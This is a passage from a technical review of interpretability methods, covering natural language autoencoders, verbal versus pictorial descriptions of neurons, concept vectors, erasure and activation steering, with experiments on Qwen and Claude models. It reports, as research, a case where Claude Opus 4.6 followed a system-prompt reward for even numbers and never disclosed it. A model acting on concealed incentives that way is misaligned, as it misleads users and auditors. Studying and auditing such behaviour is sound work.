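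The standard verbalizer reads one layer at one token, but in some cases an earlier layer revealed a secret word more reliably. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier tokens. Combined with the brief supervision, these additions improved most scores, but not those for the influence of hints or the age of blog authors. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about either. Denamganaï's probe found some information about the influence of hints, though in a different Qwen model.

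Longer training did not improve every score either. Averaged over 12 runs, all scores rose in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction improved throughout and recovery of secret words improved for most of the training, but identification of a book's period got worse. Scores also fell on a test in which Qwen solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps and a judge looked for a plausible method in the explanation, such as "using Vieta's formula".

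Bazzani and Mossing suspect that such information contributes little to reconstruction, so wording that helps more gradually replaces it in an explanation of limited length. A solution method may determine the answer but account for only a small part of the variation among activations. If they are right, someone who wants to know how a model solves problems may learn more from an NLA that stopped training early, even though it explains less variance.

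## Words and pictures compared on the same activations

The reconstruction error of an NLA measures how much of an activation a text has lost, but not whether a picture would have lost less. Finding out requires using words and pictures on the same activations. One of the most detailed attempts concerns macaque neurons, whose activations are firing rates. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described the neurons in words, turned the descriptions back into pictures and predicted how the neurons would respond. The neurons came from V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and V4, an intermediate stage.

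### From top images to a description and back

A monkey can't look at a million photographs, so Lad and colleagues used digital twins, networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. A twin consists of some layers of an existing image network plus a small part fitted to each neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings used to build the twins, in which monkeys viewed 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session. Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, 438 in V1 and 205 in V4. The V4 neurons are about half of those recorded, and the other half may be harder to describe.

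For each neuron, the procedure has five steps:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and a program picks the 15 with the strongest response.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro writes a caption for each one, detailed enough for someone to recreate the picture from it.
3. Gemini reads the 15 captions, without the pictures, and sums up what they have in common in one paragraph.
4. Gemini turns this paragraph into 15 prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, draws a new picture for each.
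5. A program rotates, shifts and slightly resizes each new picture to get the strongest response from the twin, then compares that response with those to the 1.2 million photographs.

Many of these neurons are active even without a stimulus, and some images reduce their activity. To describe what suppresses these neurons, Lad and colleagues also ran the procedure on the 15 photographs that drew the weakest response from each. As a control, they rotated, shifted and resized random photographs in the same way.

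| Neurons | In the most extreme 5%: descriptions | Control | In the most extreme 1%: descriptions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating (205) | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing (166) | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activating (438) | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing (343) | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

In V4, a paragraph of text was nearly always enough to produce pictures that should activate or suppress the neuron. One neuron's description was of a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye, and the pictures produced from it showed round, glossy forms with bright highlights. They didn't fully reflect that the neuron responds regardless of the background colour.

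The thresholds are less demanding than they look, because 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs are above the 95th percentile and 12,000 are above the 99th, while the descriptions are based on the top 15. Lad and colleagues did not compare the new pictures with those 15, so the experiment doesn't show how much activation was lost by relying on a verbal description. Like CoSy, the test also can't show whether a neuron responds to things its description leaves out.

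The control may also be too weak. Lad and colleagues say the percentages refer to each neuron's best new picture, but the control's 8.8 percent can't be a best-of-15 result, because the best of 15 random photographs would exceed the 95th percentile about 54 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without any rotation. The comparison is fair if the table shows medians, as one of their graphs does. Otherwise, the 99th percentile is the better guide, because the best of 15 unrotated photographs would exceed it only about 14 percent of the time.

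Nobody showed the new pictures to a monkey, but Karantzas and colleagues did check the twins against recordings. For neurons that images can suppress, the test photograph with the lowest predicted response tended to reduce the real neuron's activity below its baseline. Lad and colleagues point out that Gemini, Imagen and the twins were all trained on similar photographs, which could inflate the agreement between them. The control uses the same twins, so this overlap can't explain the whole result, but the descriptions might work less well for drawings or scientific images.

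### Why stripes resist description

A typical V1 neuron responds to edges or stripes with a particular orientation, spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are) and phase (where the light and dark bars fall). All three vary continuously, but everyday words describe them only roughly. "Fine, slightly tilted stripes" fits many patterns, most of which would hardly activate a given neuron.

Lad and colleagues had the program try every rotation because the image generator cannot target a neuron's preferred angle. The 96.1 percent for activating descriptions in V1 is not evidence that the text conveyed the orientation, because the search supplied it. The program changed the size by at most 10 percent, so the fineness of the stripes had to come mainly from the description.

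The descriptions could have been more precise. Neuroscientists have long described V1 neurons with Gabor functions, striped patterns that fade out towards the edges and can be specified with a handful of numbers. English can include such numbers, but Gemini's instructions for step 4 were to describe orientations and scales in "natural language (not numbers or coordinates)", so some of the imprecision resulted from that choice. Drawing the stripes with a program, using numbers in the description, would show how much of the difficulty comes from everyday words and how much from the image generator.

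Suppressing descriptions in V1 tended to work either very well or not at all. Most of those that reached the lowest 5 percent of responses also reached the lowest 1 percent, while about 40 percent failed to reach even the lowest tenth. Karantzas and colleagues used DreamSim, the program trained on human judgements of similarity, to measure how alike the example images are. For 281 of 315 V1 neurons, the suppressing images resembled one another more than they resembled random photographs. The same was true of the activating images for 293 neurons. So the failures don't seem to come from the suppressing images, which usually had something in common that the descriptions often failed to capture. Neither study tested whether a person looking at the images would have noticed it.

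Lad and colleagues leave several explanations open. Many different patterns may suppress a neuron, with a single description covering only some of them. Training texts may rarely specify exact angles, current models may be unable to represent or draw them, or language may be too coarse. They also suggest that an imprecise picture could still suppress a neuron, because many patterns do, but would miss the narrow range that activates it. That would make suppression the easier test, but it was the harder one in V1.

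### Comparing neurons by their pictures and captions

Lad and colleagues also asked whether neurons that respond alike have similar pictures and similar descriptions. They took eight top images per neuron and represented them in several ways, including the neurons' predicted responses, image embeddings from the vision network DINOv3, and caption embeddings from a small language model. Within each representation, they calculated the similarity of every pair of neurons. The 205 neurons in V4 form 20,910 pairs, so each representation gives a list of 20,910 similarities. The correlation between two lists is high if the same pairs of neurons are similar in both.

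| Representation compared with neural activity | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Embeddings of the captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Embeddings of the one-paragraph descriptions | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Embeddings of new pictures drawn from the descriptions | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Predicted neural responses to the new pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

In both areas, images match neural activity better than text does. Turning the text back into pictures recovers part of the difference, raising the correlation in V4 from 0.36 to 0.43. The image generator received only text based on the description, which suggests that the words held some information that the text comparison missed. This inference holds only if the comparison used the pictures as first drawn, because the rotation step uses the neuron's predicted responses. The language model probably measures visual similarity poorly. "A glossy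 dark sphere with a bright highlight" and "an animal's eye" share few words, but pictures of them look alike. Some of the apparent loss would then come from how the researchers measured similarity between texts.

The captions match neural activity better in V1 (0.51) than in V4 (0.36), and only the short descriptions do worse in V1. This is evidence against Lad and colleagues' suggestion that the weaker results in V1 may mark the limits of what language can express. Much of the loss in V1 seems to occur when Gemini condenses 15 long captions into one paragraph, which may drop details of angle and texture.

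The comparison also gives pictures a built-in advantage. The "neural activity" consists of predictions by twins built on image networks, and two image networks may agree partly because they process pictures in similar ways. Testing against recordings from the monkeys would be fairer.

### What captions leave out

Several other studies from 2026 measure what captions leave out of images. *RAVEN* (2026), which describes a visual memory system for navigation, gives the example of a captioning model that may label a photograph of chicken thighs "meat in a refrigerator". A later search for chicken thighs will miss that caption, whereas an embedding of the photograph keeps the distinction. In *TextTeacher* (2026), a simple classifier that received only caption embeddings named the right class for at most about 53 percent of images. The captions contained clues about the object, but often not enough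 detail to identify it.

Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, controlled what the captions omitted. They used pictures of handwritten digits that varied in six attributes, including the digit itself, colour, thickness and swelling. Each caption named the digit and three of the other five, chosen at random. They trained a small version of CLIP on these pairs and broke its image embeddings down into sparse autoencoder features. Another network then used the caption to turn down features that weren't relevant to it. Attributes named in the caption remained about as easy to identify from the edited embedding as before, while accuracy on the others fell nearly to chance. The original embedding therefore contained the attributes the caption left out.

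The method also worked to some extent on photographs. For captions that mentioned two objects, Mahajan and colleagues edited the sparse features of the image embedding once for each object. The result was closer to the chosen object 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent when they edited the embedding directly. Chance would give 50 percent.

In all these cases, English has words for what is missing. The captioner could have written "chicken thighs", and every attribute of the digits has a name. The omissions are evidence of how people and models write captions rather than of what language can express. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) treats the loss as something training can reduce, and uses reinforcement learning to make captions more precise.

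Omissions in training captions can nevertheless limit what a model can do with words later. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) analyses a simplified form of CLIP's training with fixed image features. If the captions mention neither of two concepts, the best text embeddings for them are identical, because no caption pulls either embedding towards a particular image and the rest of the training loss treats both the same. The images of the two concepts may still have different embeddings. A method that uses CLIP to pick a unit's description from a list containing both names would then have no basis for choosing between them.

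The limits of a tool for reading activations can also be mistaken for limits of language. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) studied visual tokens, the activations that represent patches of an image inside a vision-language model. Earlier researchers often read these with a vocabulary lens, which is badly suited to properties such as position. Kitano and colleagues instead split the activations into statistically independent directions and looked at the 100 patches that scored highest on each. In Qwen3-VL, one direction picked out zebras, another patches near the upper left of the picture, and another black regions. Plain English can describe a position as "near the upper left", but the lens misses it because it offers only single tokens.

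*LatentLens* (2026) supports this interpretation. It compares visual tokens with the activations of words in real sentences, rather than with the model's fixed list of word vectors, and finds the tokens much easier to interpret in words than earlier work suggested.

### A language model's activations as pixel art

Text is a natural choice for explaining a language model's activations, but pictures are possible too. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Phan, 2026) adapted the NLA by replacing the text with a picture of 32 × 32 pixels in 32 colours. They inserted this autoencoder after layer 14 of LFM3-1.7B, a small language model with 24 layers. An encoder turns each activation into a picture, a decoder turns the picture back into an activation, and the remaining layers run on that reconstructed activation.

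When the encoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, its pictures look like noise, so Furuichi and Phan assigned it target images from a set of 1,613 simple symbols, such as a ram or a cup. For each symbol's concept, they had the model write 20 paragraphs and averaged its activations just before the word for the concept appeared. At each position in the training text, the target is the symbol whose average is most similar to the current activation. A picture of a ram thus means roughly that the model is in a state that tends to come before the word "ram".

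Many positions, such as the one after "because of", don't suit any symbol. A weight w determines how strongly training pulls the picture towards its target:

w = clip((s₁ − 0.094) / 0.244, 0, 1) · σ((s₁ − s₂) / 0.01),

where s₁ and s₂ are the similarities to the best and second-best concept, clip limits the first factor to between 0 and 1, and σ again maps any number into that range. If s₁ is 0.25 and s₂ is 0.22, the weight is 0.64 · 0.95, or about 0.61. The constant 0.094 is the median of s₁, so half of all positions have no weight. For one position, the loss is then

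‖h − ĥ‖² / d + λ · w · (mean squared difference between picture and target),

with activations scaled so that guessing the mean gives a reconstruction error of about 1. Here d is the number of dimensions and λ balances the two goals.

Furuichi and Phan measured damage to the language model as its divergence from the original model, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same. If the original model gave two tokens 50 percent each, a change to 73 and 27 percent would give a divergence of about 0.12, and a change to 87 and 13 percent would give about 0.39.

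| Training | Positions | Similarity to target | Reconstruction error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without target images | All | −0.001 | 0.144 | 0.118 |
| With target images | All | 0.224 | 0.303 | 0.392 |
| With target images | Weight of zero (half) | 0.056 | 0.214 | 0.242 |
| With target images | Highest weights (a tenth) | 0.614 | 0.601 | 0.971 |

Passing the activations through pixels added little error. Most of the error came from making the pictures recognisable, and it was largest where they were most recognisable. Those positions were barely harder to begin with, since their error without target images was only 0.164. Retraining the later layers reduced the overall divergence to 0.310, but the pictures then feed into a slightly different model from the one they are supposed to explain.

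The two goals seem to conflict because a picture can hold far more information than a reader gets by recognising a symbol. A picture with 1,024 pixels and 32 possible colours per pixel can hold 5,120 bits, but a reader who can tell only which of 1,613 symbols it shows gets less than 11 bits. Any other information the later layers need must either be in deviations from the symbol, which look like noise, or be lost.

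The deviations matter because two pixel pictures that look the same to a person can lead to quite different predictions. Furuichi and Phan took the 10 percent of positions where the picture most resembled its target and gave random colours to 1 percent of the pixels, about ten. The similarity to the target barely changed, from 0.898 to 0.880, but the divergence rose from 0.653 to 1.385. With 5 percent of the pixels changed, it reached 3.591. An NLA's text is much more robust, since rewording an explanation usually changes the reconstruction only slightly.

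The recognisable part also has some effect. Furuichi and Phan replaced the whole picture at one position with the symbol for another concept. The model's most likely next word after "My favorite animal is the" was originally "elephant". It became "bird" with the symbol for a bird and "milk" with the symbol for milk. In 72 such trials, covering four positions and 18 concepts, the word for the new concept entered the top ten 37 times and came first in 14 of those. Before the replacement, the new word's typical rank at each of the four positions was between 750th and 1,350th.

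These trials show that the decoder learned which symbol belongs to which concept, but not that the model uses what the symbol depicts. The encoder and decoder started with no information about pictures, so swapping the "cat" and "milk" symbols before training would presumably have given much the same result. The symbols work like a fixed list of 1,613 labels, except that people can recognise them without reading.

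### Drawing a concept the model hasn't named

Some newer models can generate both text and images, so their image generators already use the model's internal activations. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) uses this to turn activations into pictures without training a decoder. Its method, V-Lens, takes the activation of one token, adjusts its average and spread, and inserts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model then generates the picture.

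Braun and colleagues tried this with questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" A model can answer "Africa" without writing "elephant", but the activation at "animal" often produced a picture of an elephant. They also read the same activations with up to three text lenses. The table shows the number of questions for which each method found the unnamed object, using the best text lens in each case.

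| Model | End of the description: pictures | Words | Best later token: pictures | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10 of 15 | 1 | 5 of 15 | 5 |
| Show-o2 | 10 of 15 | 0 | 12 of 15 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10 of 14 | 4 | 13 of 14 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 | 1 of 12 | 8 |

Pictures did far better than words at the end of the description. At later tokens, which did better depended on the model, and words were clearly better for HunyuanImage-3.0. So if a picture doesn't show the object, the activation may still contain it.

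The comparison somewhat favored pictures. A picture counted as correct if judges picked the right object from a few options, while a text lens had to rank the object's name among the top ten of all tokens. Text lenses are also designed to find words the model is likely to produce, and the next word after "the biggest land animal" is "live" rather than the animal's name. A closer text equivalent of the V-Lens would be to insert the activation into a prompt that asks for a written description.

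A stricter test used pairs of descriptions that end in the same word. For example, "trunk" should produce an elephant for one description and a tree for the other. Across the four models, both pictures were right for only 2 to 8 of 30 pairs, and two models' results were not significantly better than chance. The text lenses got no pairs right. Braun and colleagues tested objects, colours and visible states, and do not claim that the V-Lens can show numbers, relations or abstract ideas.

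### Different losses

Words and pictures lost different information in these experiments. The short descriptions of V1 neurons lost exact angles and positions, which any picture of stripes shows. The pixel pictures had no symbol for much of what a language model needs to continue a sentence, and that information ended up in details that people can't read. A picture also has to show a specific case, so conveying "regardless of the background colour" would take a series of pictures, and the viewer would still have to notice that the colour varies.

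Part of this pattern comes from the choice of network. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to images, while a language model has learned to predict text. Training also matters, because an NLA starts with a language model's knowledge of English, whereas the Pixel Auto-Encoder is a small network trained from scratch, in a single run, on one set of symbols. Pictures might preserve much more information if a good image generator replaced it.

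The reconstruction scores can't show whether words or pictures explain activations better. With target images, the Pixel Auto-Encoder has an error of 0.303, or about 70 percent of the variance explained, which is within the 60 to 80 percent that NLAs typically reach. But the models, layers and scaling differ, and much of the information preserved in the pixels is invisible to a reader. For a fairer comparison, researchers could train both kinds of autoencoder on the same layer of the same model. Another model would paraphrase each text and redraw each picture before reconstruction, so that the reconstruction would depend only on what a person could understand from them.

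## Interventions on named concepts

Prediction and reconstruction tests leave the network unchanged, so a description can pass them even if no later layer uses the concept it names. To find out whether a later layer does, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes as the description implies. Esser and colleagues did this by letting the digit factor drift, and Furuichi and Phan did it by replacing one pixel picture with another.

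Šekrst and Geld describe such a test on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an analysis of its features suggested that it represented Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Someone who thought the Texas feature stood for cattle ranching would not have predicted this answer. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, but Claude itself gave the new answer, so the test didn't depend entirely on the substitute's accuracy.

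### Directions defined by example images

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is an early method for measuring how much a network depends on a named concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define the concept with pictures. For "striped", the user collects photographs of striped things, and 30 can be enough. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activations for these photographs at one layer from its activations for random images. The concept's direction *v* is a unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

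The next step is to calculate how a small move along *v* would affect the score for a class, such as zebra. If f(x) is the activation for image x, and h turns an activation into the zebra score, this sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If a move towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a score of 0.9 can reflect a large effect or a tiny one.

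Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They keep a result only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer.

The TCAV paper also tests the method on networks for which it could estimate whether the picture or a caption mattered more. The training images showed zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the picture, and the four networks differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. Accuracy on images without captions then indicated how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers the more important cue varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. Fifty people who were shown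 heatmaps of the important pixels, rather than TCAV scores, identified the more important cue 52 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

TCAV reports its result under a word, which may not match the examples the user supplied. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of CEOs to define a direction and sorted pictures of stripes by it, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the classifier had learned about suits from the photographs. If a network's decisions were sensitive to this direction, it would be a mistake to conclude that the network uses the concept of a CEO. Sorting other images by the direction is an easy way to discover such a problem.

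TCAV can still be useful to an expert. In a network that graded an eye disease from 0 to 4, a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted wanted it to rely less on this sign. But a derivative only describes the effect of a very small change, so it doesn't show whether the network would have made the same prediction without the concept.

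### Erasing concepts from a list

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, answer that question by erasing concepts and running the rest of the network on what remains. They look for two kinds of sets:

- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction when they erase every other concept on the list. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was enough.
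- A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction when they keep every other concept. For some of the ships, "bay" and "countryside" formed such a set. Here "countryside" counted negatively, because the activation pointed away from it.

In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that removing any concept from it would make it fail. A single image can have hundreds of such explanations.

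Unlike TCAV, this method gets its directions from words. The direction for "harbour" is the average of CLIP's embeddings of many captions, such as "a photo of a harbour". If the network under study is not CLIP, a linear map converts its activation to CLIP's space before the erasure, and a second map converts the result back afterwards.

Canizales and colleagues compare three ways to erase a concept. Their own replaces the activation z with

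r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t), where G = CᵀC.

The columns of C are the concept directions, and G⁺ is a generalised inverse of G. Cᵀz gives the current strength of each concept, and t gives the desired strengths, which are zero for erased concepts and unchanged for the others. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the formula subtracts the part of z that lies along each erased direction. A second method, SPLiCE, rewrites the activation as a sum of a few concepts and leaves out the unwanted ones. A third, LEACE, changes activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

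The number of possible sets doubles with every word added to the list. To keep the search manageable, the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves a prediction away from the original one. In tests with abductive explanations, this assumption held in 53 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the network and the kind of prediction. An abductive explanation is therefore not guaranteed to work for every combination of the remaining concepts. Contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption.

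### Testing whether a list is long enough

Erasure also makes it possible to test the list as a whole. Canizales and colleagues erase every listed concept from every image and calculate

α = (number of images whose prediction changes) / (number of images).

The user chooses a minimum for α. If α is below this minimum, many predictions stay the same without any of the listed concepts, so the list is too limited to explain them.

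Suppose a network sorts 1,000 photographs into ten equally common classes, and the list has 50 words, mostly for animals and colours. Erasing all 50 changes 420 predictions, so α is 0.42. Most of the 580 unchanged predictions are for trucks, cars and planes, which the network evidently recognises by features the list doesn't name. After the user adds 100 words, including "wheel", "metal" and "wing", erasing the whole list changes 780 predictions and α rises to 0.78. If the minimum is 0.75, only the longer list passes.

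Even a perfect list may not reach an α of 1. If erasure removed all information about the image, the network would give the same answer every time, for example "frog". The 100 photographs it had already classified as frogs would keep their prediction, so α would be 0.9.

For the real test, the researchers started with about 13,000 common caption words and removed function words and near-duplicates, which left 1,500. They ranked these by how strongly each was present or absent in the images on average. With CLIP as the classifier, the top 150 words gave an α of at least 0.75 for all three erasure methods. Ranking by frequency instead, the top 150 gave less than 0.375 for two of the methods, and 650 words were needed to reach 0.75. Longer lists scored higher but could make finding all the explanations take too long.

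The result depends on both the word list and the erasure method. With LEACE, the top 50 words already gave an α of 0.875, while the same words gave less than 0.5 with the other two methods. A low α can therefore result from weak erasure rather than missing words.

A high α is also weaker evidence than it seems, because CLIP's space has only 512 dimensions. With the formula above, erasing any 512 words with independent directions would leave nothing of the activation, even if the words were unrelated to the images. Erasing 150 random directions would remove about 29 percent of a typical vector's squared length. Ranking words by strength favours directions in which the activations have large components, so erasing those words removes more. The test can show that a list is too short, but showing that the words themselves matter would require comparing the list with an equal number of random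 directions.

Some of the explanations suggest that this is a real problem. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations that applied to the most images. One explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues treat such concepts as signs that a network relies on irrelevant cues, but it seems unlikely that CLIP uses the concept of a fairy to classify farmland. The direction for "fairy" may overlap with one for a colour or texture that is relevant to the classification. In that case, the erasure affected the prediction, but "fairy" is the wrong word for what was erased.

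Erasure can also be incomplete. In one check, the researchers trained a separate classifier to detect wheels in a network's activations. Its score for images with wheels fell only from 0.92 to 0.79 after they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapped the result back. Erasing "ears", which the images did not show, lowered the score to 0.84. The word "wheels" and the labelled pictures used to train the classifier evidently defined somewhat different directions. A prediction that does not change after "wheels" is erased may therefore still depend on wheels.

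### Removing parts of CLIP by their descriptions

A more practical test of descriptions is whether they help people correct a model. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) tests this on CLIP's attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from different places in the image. CLIP's final representation is a sum of contributions from its layers, and each attention layer's contribution is a sum over its heads. Because CLIP represents images and texts in the same space, researchers can compare each head's contribution directly with sentences.

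Their program, TextSpan, chooses from 3,498 sentences, most of them general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It first picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across many images. It then subtracts that direction from the outputs and the remaining sentences, and repeats. For one head, the top sentences included "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle". For another, they included "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" and sentences naming other places. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 sentences could express, and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3 to 72.8 percent.

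They then used the descriptions to reduce CLIP's reliance on misleading backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. Models often misclassify a water bird on land because of the background. The researchers read the descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to deal with location, and replaced each head's contribution with its average over many images. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads, five times, and reported the best result. The table shows each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it classified least accurately.

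| CLIP model | Location heads removed | Best of five random removals | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-L-14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

The descriptions were clearly useful, since choosing heads by them beat the best random choice for every model, by 15 points for ViT-L-14 and by 5 to 6 for the others. But the experiment doesn't test the individual sentences in the descriptions. Removing a head removes everything it contributes, so removing one that responded to the colour of water would have worked just as well as removing one that recognised places.

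Gandelsman and colleagues measured only what heads add directly to the final representation, not their effect on later layers. Some heads had no clear role. The researchers suggest that such a head may not correspond to any one property, that their sentences may not describe its property, or that it may have meaning only in combination with other heads.

### Editing a description to change an activation

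Natural language autoencoders make interventions easier to specify, because a researcher can edit the text explanation of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

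The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original text into ĥ_orig and the edited text into ĥ_edit. With Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig, they then changed the model's own activation *h* at the line break to

h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

Here α is the strength of the intervention, as a fraction of the activation's length. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the two reconstructions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Then Δ is (0.2, −0.2), and dividing it by its length gives about (0.71, −0.71). With α = 0.5, the formula adds 2.5 times this direction to h, so the new activation is about (4.77, 2.23).

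Using the difference cancels errors that both reconstructions share and preserves any information in *h* that is missing from the text. But dividing by ‖Δ‖ discards the size of the change, so an edit that barely moves the reconstruction is applied as strongly as one that moves it a lot.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed intervention may therefore just mean that researchers changed the wrong layer or too few tokens.

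The researchers also raise a simple objection to this success. The edited text contained "mouse", so the added direction may have made that word more likely in general without changing any plan.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of one token at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting directions over five explanations, and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without the intervention or with a random direction. All its answers were still numbers, and a general preference for the word "penalty" would not explain a switch to odd ones. However, the model's behaviour depended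 on small details of the prompt, and the experiment could not be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that precedes the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld suggest more cautiously that the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalised, because the added direction carries the content of the edit. On this reading, the activation affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since all three would presumably shift in the same direction.

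*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests single claims in NLA explanations by reversing one and leaving the rest alone. It warns that changing more than the target claim can make that claim seem several times better grounded in the activation than it is. The rabbit edit changed the animal, its food and the rhyme words together, so the result can't show which change mattered.

### Effects that the words do not mention

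*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used NLA edits to influence how a small Qwen model reasons before it answers a mathematics problem. The last paragraph of an explanation usually predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced it with a prediction either that the model would continue its derivation or that it would write "Wait, let me double-check that", then added the resulting direction at a single paragraph break with a strength of 0.25. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt.

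| Direction added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits had the effect described in their text, and the random direction had little effect. This is better evidence than a single successful edit, because the two texts shifted the same model in opposite directions. But the result holds only for weak interventions. At greater strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the outcome no longer depended on the text's content.

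Vitenko then averaged the "continue" edits from 35 places in one solution and added the average at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, now at full strength. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. In tests on other problems, adding random directions did not shorten the answers.

A comparison with a second direction suggests that the intervention changed more than doubt. Vitenko built the second direction without an NLA, from the average difference between activations before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait". At equal strength, each direction removed about 90 percent of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, but the NLA direction shortened the median reasoning by 55 percent and the other by only 27 percent. If both had affected only the expression of doubt, the reductions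 in length should have been similar.

The intervention also had effects that nobody could have predicted from the edited sentence. On difficult competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points, and the model switched to Chinese in 37 percent of its attempts. Checking only the intended effect would have missed these changes, just as checking only for beards would have missed the change of gender in the faces that Esser and colleagues edited. Reversing the "continue" direction made the model express more doubt, as expected. A direction averaged from the "doubt" edits did not, although a single such edit had worked. A word can therefore correctly describe the effect of a direction in one setting but not in another.

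A successful edit may also be weak evidence that the original explanation was accurate. The edits worked even though the NLA explained only 30 percent of the variance for activations from reasoning texts, and one explanation quoted a sentence that the model had never written. Vitenko did not test whether the same two predictions would work in a generic text, without the verbalizer's account of the activation. If they did, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn an English sentence into an effective intervention, but not that the verbalizer had described the activation correctly.

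## Reports from model audits and chess training

Auditors of a new model often start with a strange transcript and no idea what caused it. Anthropic used NLAs in this situation when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The auditors needed the NLA text to give them ideas worth checking, rather than to confirm a concept they already had in mind.

### From Russian replies to faulty training data

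Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one such transcript, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then counted how often the explanations named each language in five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. The language of the later reply came up persistently, and other foreign languages almost never did.

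According to the explanations, the model's activations represented the user as a non-native speaker and repeatedly referred to the user's real language. This suggested that someone might have translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, so that the model learned to infer that language from faint traces in the English. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

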